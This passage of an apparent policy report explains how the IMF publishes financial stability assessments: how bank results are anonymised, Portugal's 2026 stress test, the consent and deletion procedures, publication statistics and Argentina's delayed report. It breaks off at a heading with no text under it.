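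### What each remedy costs the reader

The IMF reports results in aggregate or with labels such as "Bank A" and "Bank B". Teams can also report ranges or leave a result out.

| Remedy | What the public would read in the example | What the public would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | The system's capital ratio falls to 5.6% | That any bank fails, since 5.6% is above the minimum |
| Anonymous labels | Three unnamed banks end at 4%, 7% and 12% | How large the failing bank is, and so how much its failure would matter |
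| Range | One bank fails, with between 25% and 65% of the system's assets | Whether that bank is A, with less than a third of the system, or B, with almost two-thirds |
| Omission | Staff have given the results to the authorities | Anything about the result, including whether the IMF's advice follows from it |

Replacing a bank's name with a label may not hide its identity. If a team writes "Bank 2 falls from 10 percent to 4 percent", readers can identify the bank from its published accounts, which show a capital ratio of 10 percent before the test. To keep the bank anonymous, the team must also remove the starting ratio, the size, the type of business and anything else that a reader could match to a public source. Readers can learn little about the danger to the economy from the final ratios that remain.

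Reporting results without naming banks is much easier in a country with many banks of similar size. In China, staff could report how many of the 55 banks failed, and of what type, because readers could not tell which ones. In a country with three large banks, almost any useful detail identifies one of them. Anonymity can also hurt the sound banks there, because if the public learns that one of the three would fail, depositors at all three have a reason to worry.

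The IMF used to protect confidential data by leaving more out of what it published. According to the 2005 handbook, technical notes published as background to an Article IV consultation left out stress tests and information on individual institutions. Notes on stress tests are now about a hundred pages long and include scenarios, equations and results for groups of banks.

### Portugal's stress test of 2026

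Three banks hold 54 percent of the assets in Portugal's banking system, so the IMF's *Portugal Financial Sector Assessment Program Technical Note on Systemic Risk Analysis* (July 27, 2026) is a good example of how the remedies work in practice.

Staff tested the nine largest banks, which hold 85 percent of the system's assets, using figures from mid-2025. They had supervisory data on each bank, national credit register data and, for seven of the nine, a detailed database of the securities each bank held. The note lists the nine banks and sorts them into three groups of three: the largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly; smaller banks, which Portugal's central bank supervises; and subsidiaries of foreign banks.

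The test covered 2026 to 2028. The nine banks together started with a core capital ratio of 17.7 percent.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Core capital ratio in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The IMF's forecasts of October 2025 | 18.8% |
| Geopolitical | Conflict and trade wars raise prices and interest rates; economic growth drops to −3.4%; house prices suffer a 25% shock | 17.8% |
| Recessionary | A global slowdown and government debt trouble in the euro area; growth drops to −4.4%; house prices suffer a 20% shock | 16.3% |

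The banks ended the geopolitical scenario with slightly more capital than they started with, which is surprising for a severe test. The main reason is that about three-quarters of Portuguese mortgages and almost all corporate loans have variable rates or short terms, so when interest rates rise, the banks earn much more from these loans while paying depositors only a little more. In the recessionary scenario, short-term rates stay low and the banks don't get this extra income.

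Staff measured each bank against the 4.5 percent minimum plus an extra requirement that supervisors set for that bank, and then against a higher threshold that added safety buffers. No bank fell below either threshold in the main test. Readers cannot check this because the extra requirements are confidential. The IMF warns that the thresholds drawn on its charts are illustrative and differ from the ones it used.

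The note gives results for the whole sample and for the three groups, along with quartiles that show how widely the banks differ. In the first year of the recessionary scenario, the first quartile of the capital ratio was 14.2 percent, meaning that about a quarter of the banks were at or below that level. The sample has only nine banks, and under the method that spreadsheets commonly use, the first quartile of nine values is the third-lowest value. Staff do not specify their method, but if they used this one, 14.2 percent is one bank's exact result, published without its name.

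#### Where anonymity hid something important

Staff ran a further test on the banks' bonds. Portuguese banks record most of their bonds at cost, so a fall in market prices does not reduce their reported capital unless they have to sell. When staff also counted these unreported losses, two banks no longer had the full safety buffers. Their combined shortfall was 0.5 percent of the system's risk-weighted assets, or roughly €0.9 billion, based on a passage elsewhere in the note where staff equate €2.5 billion with 1.35 percent of the same total. The note does not name the two banks or show how the shortfall is divided between them.

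This result seems to conflict with a rule that staff cite later in the same note, which forbids them to disclose results that combine fewer than three banks. If one of the two banks knew its own shortfall, it could subtract that figure from the total to find the other's. Perhaps the rule covers only some of the data, but the IMF does not explain the discrepancy.

Staff did apply the rule in the liquidity test, and so withheld important information from readers. In the harshest of three scenarios, in which depositors and other lenders withdraw heavily from individual banks, three banks ran short of cash by the fifth or sixth month. A few ran short earlier, but staff could not reveal how many or when. The timing matters because a central bank has months to respond to a shortfall in the fifth month, but perhaps only days to respond to one in the first week. The shortfalls were fairly small,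 between 0.1 and 3.5 percent of total assets.

The group results still reveal some information about individual banks. The three foreign subsidiaries had a combined shortfall of as much as 2.5 percent of their assets, so at least one of three banks on a published list must have run short. If no bank's shortfall exceeded 3.5 percent of its own assets, a single bank could account for the whole gap only if it held at least 71 percent of the group's assets. Published accounts would show whether any of them is that large. However, the IMF notes that the banks' foreign parents could lend them the money.

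Confidentiality also limited the team's own work. After the last mission, staff wanted to test the effect of a 40 percent fall in house prices but could no longer access the data on individual banks. They used totals for the banking system and found that the capital ratio would fall to 15.8 percent. They warned that this method might miss "pockets of vulnerability". The executive summary of Portugal's FSSA omits the warning and states that banks can absorb a 40 percent fall. This is probably true of most banks, since 15.8 percent is more than three times the basic minimum, but an average cannot show that it is true of every bank.

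### What an outsider can reproduce

A skilled outsider can reproduce much of the Portuguese test because the note gives the scenarios, the assumed changes in bond yields, the main equations and many of the estimated coefficients. For instance, ten-year euro interest rates jump by 1.57 percentage points in both market scenarios. A critic can argue that this is too mild, or that the model for deposit rates uses too little data, without seeing any bank's files.

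The bank-level results are out of reach, because the equations need private inputs. To estimate how many of a bank's loans would go bad, staff used this formula:

PD(bank, later) = N[ G(PD(bank, start)) + G(PD(country, later)) − G(PD(country, start)) ]

PD is the probability that a borrower defaults within a year. G converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, and N converts the position back into a probability. The formula moves each bank's PD along the curve by the same distance as the country's PD.

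In the geopolitical scenario, the default rate for Portuguese households rises from 1.1 to 1.6 percent. The formula then gives about 2.8 percent for a bank that starts at 2 percent, and about 0.8 percent for one that starts at 0.5 percent. Anyone can do this calculation, but the starting rate comes from supervisory records of how each bank's loans have performed. An outsider has to guess it from published accounts, and the guess affects every later step.

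The same is true of the dates when each bank's loans change their interest rate, and of the bonds each bank holds. A researcher could build a rival test from public data, much as the IMF did for American banks in 2020, and compare its totals with the IMF's. If they differed, the researcher could not tell whether the IMF had made a mistake or had better data. An error in one bank's figures could easily go unnoticed if it was too small to make the total look strange.

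The country's own authorities can check more, because they hold the original data and the IMF's protocol lets the team share sensitive information with any national authority entitled to receive it. Portugal's central bank could therefore check the calculation for each bank and challenge mistakes before publication. But it also supervises some of those banks, so it has more reason to object to a result that is too harsh than to one that is too favorable.

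## How a country consents to publication, step by step

A government can stop the IMF from publishing an IMF team's findings, but it can do little to change them. The Executive Board set these terms in its transparency decision, last amended on November 15, 2024. The IMF's *2025 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy* contains the binding text, and the July 2026 guidance note covers how staff should apply it. Publication of an FSSA is "voluntary but presumed", which means the IMF needs the member's consent and encourages the member to give it.

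### Why the IMF needs consent

Article XII, Section 8 of the IMF's founding treaty lets the IMF tell a member its views informally at any time. It also lets the IMF publish a report made to a member about conditions that "directly tend to produce a serious disequilibrium in the international balance of payments". (The balance of payments records a country's transactions with the rest of the world.) Publishing such a report requires 70 percent of the total voting power, according to the amended text in the Government of Indonesia's *Peraturan Presiden No 89 Tahun 2012* (2012). The original 1944 text, in a copy from the National Library of New Zealand, required two-thirds.

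The IMF interprets Section 8 to mean that, outside the one case the section describes, it may not publish its views on a member without that member's agreement. Section 8 does not mention consent, and in the 1944 text the passage just before it allows the IMF to publish other reports it considers desirable. The interpretation is still sensible, because requiring a special majority would serve little purpose if the IMF could publish the same criticism without one.

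It is less clear that the treaty covers an FSSA. The IMF's Legal Department takes "its views" to mean the Executive Board's views, but an FSSA presents the staff's views. In practice the IMF requires consent for both, and cites the treaty as the reason in its standard notices. The Board may have more freedom to relax the rule for staff reports than those notices suggest.

The 70 percent exception has little practical effect. Members with slightly more than 30 percent of the votes can block it, and it does not cover serious trouble in a country's banks that leaves international payments undisturbed. The Board's decision leaves the power in place, but the IMF has never tried to use it.

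### Before the report reaches the Board

Suppose the Board is due to consider a country's FSSA on Monday, June 1. The authorities have already commented on the aide-mémoire and the supporting papers, but staff may not show them a draft of the FSSA, because the IMF does not want governments to negotiate its wording. Staff should, however, check with the authorities any passage that describes their views. Staff should also have raised every major issue in earlier discussions, so the authorities ought to know what the FSSA criticizes before they read it.

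Once staff have sent the report to the Board, the authorities can request changes within narrow limits. If they disagree with the findings, they can also write a reply for publication with the report, as China's representative did in 2025.

IMF staff must explain the publication rules to the authorities before the report goes to the Board. They can hand over a three-page summary, the *Transparency Policy Information Sheet for Country Authorities*. The explanation matters because, under the ordinary procedure, a government can consent by doing nothing.

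### The timetable for consent

The IMF calls its ordinary procedure "non-objection". Before the Board finishes its consideration on June 1, the member can object to publication, ask for more time, or consent on condition that it and the IMF agree on deletions. If it does none of these, it has consented, and the IMF publishes the report without asking again. When the Board concludes an assessment without a meeting, the deadline is the date of that decision.

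A member can opt out of this procedure, in which case the IMF needs its explicit consent every time. The table shows both timetables.

| Date | Ordinary procedure | Member that has opted out |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, May 28 | Authorities should have requested corrections and deletions by now | The same |
| Monday, June 1 (Board date) | Silence by the end of the meeting counts as consent | Silence does not count as consent |
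| Wednesday, June 3 | Press release due | The same |
| Monday, June 15 | Silence from a member that asked for time counts as consent, unless it asks again | Decision due, unless requests for changes are pending |
| Monday, June 29 | Silence after a second request for time counts as consent, and the member cannot ask again | Decision due if requests for changes were pending on June 15 |

For example, a finance ministry might want to read a translation first and have its Executive Director ask for more time on June 1. If the ministry then does nothing more, the IMF treats it as having consented on June 15. The director can ask once more before that date, which moves the deadline to June 29. After this second request, the ministry can keep the report from the public only by objecting. The same timetable applies to a member that made its consent conditional on deletions.

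Under non-objection, a government that wants secrecy has to ask for it, and an official has to take responsibility for the request. This probably makes little difference to a government determined to suppress a report, but it should matter more where officials are slow, mildly reluctant, or unsure which ministry should answer.

The Board added the deadlines in 2024 because some reports were still coming out after long delays. Directors broadly supported the change, but the IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024) records that a number of them wanted more flexibility for translation, domestic approvals and governments with few staff. A few wanted to abolish the right to opt out, while a few others stressed that it should stay.

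The deadlines apply to the member's decision. Disputes over the text can still delay publication after the member has consented, because the IMF publishes only once it has settled any pending requests for changes. It won't consider requests that arrive after June 29, but neither the decision nor the guidance sets a date for settling earlier ones. A government could therefore gain some time by contesting the text.

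The rules are also slightly unclear about late objections. Under the decision, members should object before the Board finishes, or within the extra time they have requested. But the guidance provides for a public notice if a member objects "at any time". This suggests that a member could still stop a report after its silence had counted as consent, as long as the IMF had not yet published it.

#### Opting out

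To opt out, a member notifies the IMF in writing through its Executive Director. The choice covers all the member's country documents, including the staff reports on its Article IV consultations. The IMF's Secretary notes the choice on each document's cover memorandum. Each year, the IMF publishes the names of the members that have opted out.

A member that has opted out should still announce its decision by June 15, or by June 29 if requests for changes were pending on June 15. If it misses the deadline, the report stays unpublished, so the member can leave the matter undecided for years without having to refuse.

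#### The press release

The press release follows a separate, faster timetable, and the IMF should issue it within two business days of the Board's consideration. Silence again counts as consent unless the member has opted out. When the Board considers an FSSA on its own, the press release gives some facts about the country's financial system and the IMF's assessment of its stability. That assessment closely follows the chair's summary of the Board discussion. When the Board considers the FSSA together with an Article IV consultation, one press release covers both.

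If the IMF issues the press release before the report, it must state whether the member has agreed to publish the report, has refused or needs more time. Some directors objected to this in 2024 as unnecessary and inconsistent with voluntary publication. Their objection has some force, because disclosing a refusal puts more pressure on the government to consent. But the IMF cannot keep the public informed of the Board's work without creating some pressure.

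A member that has agreed to publish the report can ask the IMF to release it and the press release together within seven days, by June 8. The member cannot publish the report without the press release, but it can publish the press release alone, which gives the public a summary of the Board's views and none of the staff's analysis. The press release can be much vaguer than the report, as it was in China's case.

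### What the public learns when a country refuses

If a member refuses to publish its FSSA, the IMF posts a factual statement on its web page for that country. The statement follows a template. It gives the date the Board concluded its consideration, says the discussion drew on a staff report, and adds that the authorities "have not consented to the publication of the staff report". It does not give reasons or describe the findings.

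If a member has opted out and missed its deadline, the IMF uses a different template, which states that the authorities have not yet communicated a decision. The IMF does not need this template for reports under the ordinary procedure, because it publishes them if the member remains silent.

The IMF does not need the authorities' consent to issue a factual statement and does not consult them about it. The statement stays on the page until the report appears. If the press release is late or the member refuses it, the IMF issues a similar statement instead.

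The guidance and the decision differ on timing. Suppose a member asks for time twice and then objects on June 20. Under the guidance, the IMF posts the statement immediately. Under the decision, it does so after 28 days, on June 29. The difference is only nine days, but it would be better if the two agreed.

A government can change its mind and consent at any later date. If more than 90 days have passed since the Board date, the IMF publishes the report in a "low-profile manner" and leaves it off the list of new items on its website, to avoid presenting old information as new. This also lets a government wait until a critical report is out of date, release it with little attention, and still say that it published the report.

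### What the authorities can change

A member may request corrections, additions to the account of its own views, and deletions.

**Corrections** may fix typographical errors, factual mistakes, misstatements of the authorities' views, and sentences that readers could plausibly misunderstand. They apply to both the version sent to the Board and the published one. Staff may not use them to improve the presentation, add newer data or make a government more willing to publish. A forecast counts as the staff's opinion, so a finance ministry that expects growth of 3 percent cannot have staff change their forecast of 1 percent as a correction. It can, however, ask them to fix a forecast that contradicts another figure in the same report.

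After the Board date, staff can still correct typographical and factual errors. They may make the other kinds of correction only if someone raised the problem with the Board before it finished, or if leaving the text unchanged would undermine the publication's value.

**Additions** let the authorities respond to a main issue or recommendation when the report does not give their view on it. They may use only information available during the discussions with staff, and the guidance suggests a limit of 30 to 40 words per topic. Staff must send additions to the Board at least two business days before it considers the report, which would be May 28, and they normally need the authorities' request two days before that. In 2024 many directors wanted more flexibility in how reports present the authorities' views, and a number of them considered these limits somewhat restrictive.

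**Deletions** remove text from the published version only, so the Board still considers the full report. Text can be deleted only if it meets every condition of one of two tests.

The first test is for highly market-sensitive material, mainly on exchange rates, interest rates, the financial sector and a government's ability to pay its debts:

- The material is not already public.
- It is relevant to markets in the near term.
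- It is specific enough to create a clear risk of a disruptive market reaction.

The second is for premature disclosure of the authorities' policy intentions:

- The material is not already public.
- It consists of operational details of a policy that the authorities intend to carry out.
- Disclosing those details early would, in itself, seriously undermine the authorities' ability to carry out the policy.

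Political embarrassment is not a ground for deletion. The invented sentences below show how the tests would probably apply if none of the information were public.

| Sentence in the report | Could the IMF delete it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The largest banks have enough foreign currency to meet six weeks of withdrawals at the current pace. | Probably | It is specific and urgent, and could make depositors withdraw their money faster |
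| The government will limit cash withdrawals from July 10. | Yes | Depositors would empty their accounts before the limit took effect |
| Staff expect house prices to fall by a tenth over three years. | Normally no | The IMF does not usually consider staff projections specific enough |
| Supervisors have repeatedly delayed action against banks with political connections. | No | It embarrasses the government but meets neither test |

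The first test is the harder one to apply because it depends on predicting how markets will react. A government can always argue that bad news about its banks will cause a panic. The IMF responds by asking how specific the material is. It has normally refused to delete staff views, recommendations and projections, although in rare cases it has accepted that very sensitive parts of a pessimistic scenario met the test.

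Staff may reword a sentence slightly to avoid deleting more than necessary, but they may not add anything of substance. They should not delete large portions of text, such as a whole box or appendix.

Another country can also request a deletion if the text is about it. This could easily happen in an FSSA, for instance where foreign banks own many of the local banks. The request must meet the same tests, and for an FSSA the country under review must also agree.

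#### Confidential information

The IMF's management can approve the removal of confidential information from the report under a separate procedure, even if the information meets neither deletion test. The information must not be public, and the authorities must substantiate their claim that they supplied it in confidence.

A government may find this procedure easier to use than the deletion tests, because the IMF treats doubtful cases as confidential. The government could try to invoke it for a merely embarrassing fact, but could not use it to remove the staff's own judgment, such as a criticism of its supervisors.

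The banks have no formal say in whether the IMF publishes an FSSA. Their protection is limited to information that they or their supervisor provided in confidence.

### Who decides, and what happens in a dispute

The IMF department that wrote the report receives the requests, and the Strategy, Policy, and Review Department must approve every correction, addition and deletion. The Managing Director, who heads the IMF, has formal authority over deletions but has delegated it to the director of Strategy, Policy, and Review. Having one department approve all changes should make it easier to treat countries alike.

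Staff send the Board the marked-up pages with a justification for each approved change. They must tell a government why they rejected a deletion it requested, and must explain other rejections if asked. The Board also receives a detailed annual report on all requests the reviewing department assessed. The public gets only aggregate figures, which do not show whether staff were more lenient with one country than another.

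If a government disagrees with staff about any change, it can take the matter to the IMF's management. If management does not resolve a serious disagreement, either the Managing Director or the country's Executive Director can refer it to the Board. Before the 2024 reform, this procedure covered only deletions.

The Board is not neutral, because its members represent governments, any of which may one day want a deletion from its own report. But the Board must apply the same written tests as staff, and directors have already seen the disputed passage.

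Extensive deletions could make the published report misleading. For example, if the IMF removed the results of a severe stress test and the recommendation based on them, the remaining text might suggest that the banks were sound. The decision requires the Managing Director to recommend that the Board not publish the report if he or she believes that deletions would undermine the IMF's overall assessment and credibility.

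This duty protects readers from a misleading report, but it leaves them with no report at all. It deters a government that wants credit for publishing while keeping the worst findings from readers, but not one that would be happy with no publication and could have refused consent anyway. None of the templates for factual statements covers a report that the IMF has decided to withhold, so it is unclear what the public would learn.

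After publication, the IMF may change the text only if the published version differs materially from the one the Board considered, lacks an essential part, or poses a significant legal, reputational or operational risk to the IMF. The IMF must then add a note explaining the change.

### Weaker rules for the supporting papers

Technical notes and Detailed Assessment Reports are outside the Board's transparency decision because staff do not write them for the Board. The IMF describes their publication as voluntary, and both the member and IMF management must agree to it. The non-objection procedure does not apply, so a paper stays unpublished if the member never answers. The IMF has no deadline for publishing these papers and does not issue a factual statement if they are not published.

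The rules on editing are looser too. Staff should try to limit changes as they do for reports on technical assistance (the advice and training the IMF gives governments). Each paper should carry a general warning that the IMF may have deleted some information.

As a result, the documents with the most detailed evidence have the weakest presumption of publication. Portugal, for example, agreed to publish the technical note on its stress tests. If it had not replied, the IMF could have published the FSSA without the note.

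A Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSC) covers how far a country follows an international supervisory standard, and it goes to the Board. A country can publish its ROSC without the FSSA, but it cannot publish the FSSA without the ROSC, so it can't release a favourable stability report while withholding the one on its supervisors. It can still withhold the longer Detailed Assessment Report.

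### The World Bank's rules

The World Bank has the opposite default. Since 2010 it has given the public access to any information it holds unless an exception applies, according to its *Access to Information*. Its *List of Exceptions* has ten entries, at least three of which could apply to a financial assessment: information that a member country or third party provided in confidence, the Bank's internal deliberations, and certain financial forecasts and analysis.

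The World Bank's rules for confidential material have much the same result as the IMF's. The Bank's *Access to Information Handbook* requires written agreement from whoever provided or owns the information before the Bank discloses it. The handbook also lets the Bank publish an aide-mémoire if the Bank and the client country agree, but the IMF and World Bank never publish the aide-mémoire from an FSAP.

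The Bank can also choose to withhold information that it would normally release. According to the Bank Information Center's *Accessing Information from the World Bank* (2026), a guide for civil society groups, a vice president makes this decision for papers that go to the Bank's Board. For other information about a single country, the Bank's director for that country usually decides. At the IMF, the power to withhold an FSSA belongs mainly to the government under review.

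When the IMF and the World Bank write a document together, the IMF needs the World Bank's authorization to publish it, in addition to any consent it needs from the country.

### Countries that borrow

The IMF expects more openness from a country that wants a loan. The Managing Director will generally not recommend that the Board approve the loan unless the country explicitly consents to publication of the staff report on its request. The same rule applies to each Board review of the country's progress under the loan programme. The country normally consents in the letter that sets out its policies, before staff send the report to the Board.

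Publication is still legally voluntary, but a country that refuses will probably not get the loan. If it withdraws consent after the Board has approved the loan, management will generally not support its later requests and reviews until the earlier report is published. The country also cannot normally delete the targets it has agreed to meet. If it refuses a press release, the IMF still publishes a factual statement of the Board's decision on the loan.

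This rule works because the IMF controls a loan that the country needs. The IMF has no comparable leverage over a country that undergoes a stability assessment but does not want to borrow. The rule applies only to the staff report on the loan, so a borrowing government could publish its loan documents, receive the money and still refuse to publish its FSSA. If staff repeat some of the assessment's findings in the loan report, the stricter rule covers those passages.

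## What has been published, changed and withheld

Governments rarely use their right to withhold an FSSA from the public. The Board considered 22 FSSAs from 2021 to 2023, and the IMF had published 20 of them by its cut-off dates. The newest figures are in the IMF's annual report *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026), which staff completed in May 2026, but its publication data stop in June 2024.

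| Year the Board considered the FSSA | Considered | Published | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 | 4 (100%) | 17 days |
| 2022 | 8 | 7 (88%) | 7 days |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 14 days |

With totals this small, one report changes the rate by ten percentage points or more, so the fall after 2021 is not a trend. There were only four reports in 2021 because the IMF had suspended most assessments early in the pandemic.

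The IMF counts a report as published if it comes out by June 30 of the year after the Board considered it. A report considered in January 2023 therefore had almost 18 months to come out, and one considered that December had about six. The IMF counts any report that misses the deadline as unpublished and leaves it out of the average time to publication, so that average covers only governments that published fairly promptly.

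### Who withheld reports

Five members had not published all their reports from 2023 by the cut-off: Bahrain, Djibouti, El Salvador, Panama and Zimbabwe. The IMF's list covers both FSSAs and Article IV staff reports and does not show which kind each member withheld.

The IMF's other tables show one missing FSSA and four missing consultation reports, so each of the five members must have withheld exactly one document. Two of the missing consultation reports were for the Middle East and Central Asia, the IMF region that includes Bahrain and Djibouti. One was for sub-Saharan Africa, which must be Zimbabwe's, and one was for Latin America and the Caribbean. If the tables are consistent, the missing FSSA was either El Salvador's or Panama's.

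As of March 2026, 27 members had opted out of the non-objection procedure: Bahrain, Brazil, Bulgaria, Cabo Verde, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Egypt, Guyana, Haiti, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Maldives, Nicaragua, Oman, Panama, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Suriname, Syria, Timor-Leste, Trinidad and Tobago, Turkmenistan, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan and Yemen.

Whether a member has opted out does not reliably predict whether it will withhold a report. Brazil and Saudi Arabia have opted out, but both have published their latest FSSA. Djibouti, El Salvador and Zimbabwe have not opted out, and each withheld a report. Members that opt out do tend to publish later. The 27 that have done so are only about a seventh of the membership. According to the IMF's 2024 background paper on publication trends, 16 of them accounted for 28 percent of the consultation and loan reports published more than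 four weeks late between 2014 and 2022.

### Changes to the text

In its annual figures, the IMF groups changes to FSSAs under "Other", along with changes to background papers on selected economic issues and several kinds of programme report. The figures therefore do not show changes to FSSAs separately.

| Requests in the "Other" category | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions requested | 1 | 21 | 6 |
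| Deletions approved | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Corrections requested | 147 | 275 | 287 |
| Corrections approved | 76% | 79% | 79% |

Reviewers thus approved about three deletions in three years across the whole category. The 2024 paper gives figures for FSSAs alone. From 2014 to 2022 the IMF approved 27 percent of the deletions requested in them, compared with 64 percent in consultation and loan reports. Governments asked for less than one deletion per FSSA on average but about seven corrections (14 in 2021), so most of the disagreement is evidently over facts and wording.

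The IMF's headline deletion rate is much higher, but it covers consultation and loan reports and includes deletions that the IMF itself requires. In 2023, 38 percent of these published reports had deletions. Since June 2022, staff have had to remove certain results of the IMF's debt analysis from reports on countries that borrow in financial markets, such as the near-term risk rating and the automatic signal of whether debt is sustainable. The Board still sees these results, but they are not published even if the government wants them to be. Excluding the mandatory deletions lowers the rate to 15 percent overall and from 67 percent to 2 percent for advanced economies. The "Other" category is the same with or without them. The IMF's main 2024 review found no sign so far that the deleted debt results were market-sensitive, but the IMF wanted more experience before changing the rule.

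Since 2017, these counts have excluded corrections of typographical errors and minor factual errors. They also exclude requests that mission chiefs, who lead the country teams, did not pass on to the reviewers. About 70 percent of mission chiefs said they passed on all or nearly all requests, and the rest said they dropped those they thought the rules did not allow. Governments' requests therefore fail more often than the approval rates suggest. The counts also do not show how much text each request removed, which can be substantial. L'Orient Today reported that the IMF took more than a dozen pages out of Lebanon's 2017 assessment.

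When IMF staff review the transparency policy, they also check whether a sample of past changes followed the rules. The *2013 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy* found that about 5 percent of deletions, and 10 percent of corrections made to remove an ambiguity, did not fully comply. In one case, staff had written that an advanced economy's disclosure of financial data "falls short of best international practice". The government obtained a "correction" that put a sentence praising its banks' disclosures before the criticism. In another, an emerging economy wanted to remove a reference to possible deposit withdrawals and banks' need for new capital. Staff at first refused because the passage was not specific enough to meet the test, but later agreed to remove it.

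The 2024 check found the same rate for deletions but only 1 percent for corrections. This is encouraging, but the department that approves the changes also did the checking.

### What happened each time the rule changed

The IMF did not allow countries to publish their FSSAs during the trial of 1999 and 2000, but made publication voluntary in 2001. In December 2009 the Board extended the "voluntary but presumed" rule to FSSAs, effective 2010, and introduced consent by non-objection. The 2013 review set 14 days as the standard for prompt publication, and the 2024 review added the deadlines for governments to decide.

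| Years | Rule for FSSAs | Considered | Published | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–05 | Voluntary | 55 | 75% | 39 days |
| 2006–08 | Voluntary | 60 | 63% | 84 days |
| 2009–12 | Presumed from 2010 | 70 | 73% | 52 days |
| 2013 | Presumed | 11 | 82% | 28 days |
| 2014–22 | Presumed, with a 14-day standard | 90 | 86% | 25 days |

The first change had by far the clearest effect, since nobody could publish before it. The effect of presumed publication is much less clear. The publication rate was 75 percent in 2009, the last year of voluntary publication, and 67, 82 and 65 percent in the next three years. IMF staff concluded in 2013 that the new rule had not meaningfully raised the rate.

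The 2013 review gives 65 percent for 2009–12 as a whole, which would make the new rule look even weaker. That figure is probably an error, because the same review lists 50 published reports out of 70, or 71 percent. The IMF later counted 51, which gives the 73 percent in the table. The figure for 2003–05 is also slightly inflated, because the IMF used one cut-off date for all three years, which gave the earliest reports longer to appear.

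Presumed publication may have had so little effect because IMF staff did not apply it and kept asking governments for explicit consent. The 2013 review attributed long delays mainly to "staff's reluctance to enforce the presumption of publication", and the 2024 review found the same practice. Most of the record since 2010 is therefore evidence of how governments respond when the IMF asks for consent, and there is very little evidence of what happens when silence counts as consent.

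Publication improved after 2013, but the 2013 review can explain only part of the improvement. The average wait first rose, to 43 days in 2014 and 58 in 2015, and did not fall below 20 days until 2019. With so few reports, the difference between publication rates of 73 and 86 percent is about the smallest that chance would not easily explain.

At least two other causes are plausible. One is that the global financial crisis receded, so bad news about banks became less dangerous to publish. The share of consultation and loan reports with deletions on financial matters fell from 12 percent in 2009–12 to 5 percent in 2014–22, which fits this explanation.

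Compulsory assessments also changed which countries the IMF assessed. The 29 jurisdictions on the five-year cycle after 2013 would produce about six FSSAs a year. That would have been a third of the 17 or 18 a year that the Board considered in 2009–12, but was more than half of the ten a year in 2014–22. Many of the compulsory cases are advanced economies, which published all their consultation and loan reports from 2009 to 2022. If they treat FSSAs the same way, the overall publication rate would have risen even if no government had become more open.

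The 2024 deadlines should be a better test, because they set the exact point at which staff can treat silence as consent. No published figures cover them yet. If the IMF takes as long to publish future editions as it took for the 2023 one, comparable figures for 2025 will appear in about 2028.

### Argentina's missing years

IMF staff prepared Argentina's FSSA in the spring of 2013, and the Board considered it on July 12. The IMF published it about 31 months later, in February 2016, as *Argentina* (2016). By then it was so old that the IMF added a notice that it reflected staff views at the time and did not apply to later developments.

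According to the IMF's abstract, the banking system appeared resilient to a wide range of shocks. The financial system was very small for a country at Argentina's stage of development, and deepening it depended on greater confidence in the economic outlook. In the technical note *Argentina* (2016), IMF staff warned that stress tests were conceptually difficult in Argentina and that readers should treat the results with "a high degree of caution".

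The IMF has not explained the delay. Politics is the most likely reason, because Argentina changed government in December 2015 and the report came out within three months. The record does not show whether the previous government objected to publication or never answered. If it never answered, the IMF could have published the report earlier, because the non-objection rule already applied in 2013.

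The IMF's statistics barely reflect the delay. Argentina's FSSA missed the June 2014 cut-off, so it counts as one of the two unpublished reports of 2013 and is left out of that year's average wait of 28 days. Including it would have raised the average to about 120 days.

Readers eventually received the full report, but by then it had lost most of its value. A stress test is useful while the banks still resemble the ones staff tested. After 31 months, a depositor or investor could learn from the report how Argentina's banks had looked under the previous government, but not much about whether they were safe by then.

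### Standards that nobody has graded for years

All 24 countries and territories in the FSB, and the euro area, have published their latest FSSA. The publication record is much worse for the more detailed reports that grade supervisors against international standards. The FSB lists the most recent of these reports for banking, insurance and securities markets, as of May 2024. The table below leaves out the euro area.

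| Standard | Published with the latest assessment | Latest published one is older | Nothing published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Insurance | 5 | 18 | 1 |
| Securities | 2 | 21 | 1 |

Only China (2017) and Russia (2016) had published all three gradings with their latest assessment. The Netherlands published an FSSA in April 2024, but the country's three gradings were from 2011. Indonesia's gradings for banking and securities were from 2010. Two gradings are missing. No team had assessed Saudi Arabia's insurance supervision, and a team assessed Türkiye's securities regulation in 2006, but its report was never published.

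Türkiye's is the only one of the 72 entries where a report was not published, perhaps because the country refused. Most of the other old dates mean that no team had graded the supervisor since. FSB members have promised to publish these reports, but a country can keep that promise and still have its supervisors graded very rarely. The FSB notes that assessments of euro-area countries usually no longer grade banking supervision, probably because a European body now supervises the largest banks.

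The number of summaries the Board considered also fell, from 67 Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes in 2009 to one in 2023. That one was published, so the publication rate for 2023 is 100 percent.

### Does the right to refuse make the reports more honest?

IMF staff describe the institution as both a "trusted advisor" to its members and an independent "truthteller". Defenders of the consent rule usually start from the first role. They argue that officials know things about their banks that the IMF could not easily learn elsewhere, and that these officials will speak freely only if they trust the IMF not to expose them. On this view, the right to refuse publication gives them that trust, and the better advice the IMF can then give is worth more than the few reports the public loses.

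The first premise is sound, since teams get bank-by-bank data only by agreement. The second is plausible, but it supports confidentiality more than it supports a veto. The IMF already withholds banks' figures from publication, removes information that officials gave in confidence and deletes passages that could start a panic. The veto mainly adds control over the staff's judgments, such as a finding that the supervisor is slow or too close to the banks. Supervisors would certainly like that control, but it is not obvious why they would need it to share loan data.

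Governments' behaviour gives the argument only weak support. Officials in advanced economies must expect the IMF to publish its reports, because it nearly always does, and they still provide a good deal of data. Defenders can fairly reply that governments value the veto as insurance, even if they never use it. Nobody can test this directly, because the programme has always included a veto since publication began. But consent to publication does not guarantee that a government will share its data with staff. China agreed to publish its 2025 report and still did not provide the loan data that staff most wanted.

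The last premise depends on which reports remain unpublished. Governments had left 13 of the 90 FSSAs from 2014 to 2022 unpublished by the cut-off, a modest 14 percent. But governments choose which reports to withhold, and they have most reason to withhold those with bad findings. If they do, the unpublished reports contain a disproportionate share of what depositors and investors needed to know.

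#### What officials and staff told the IMF

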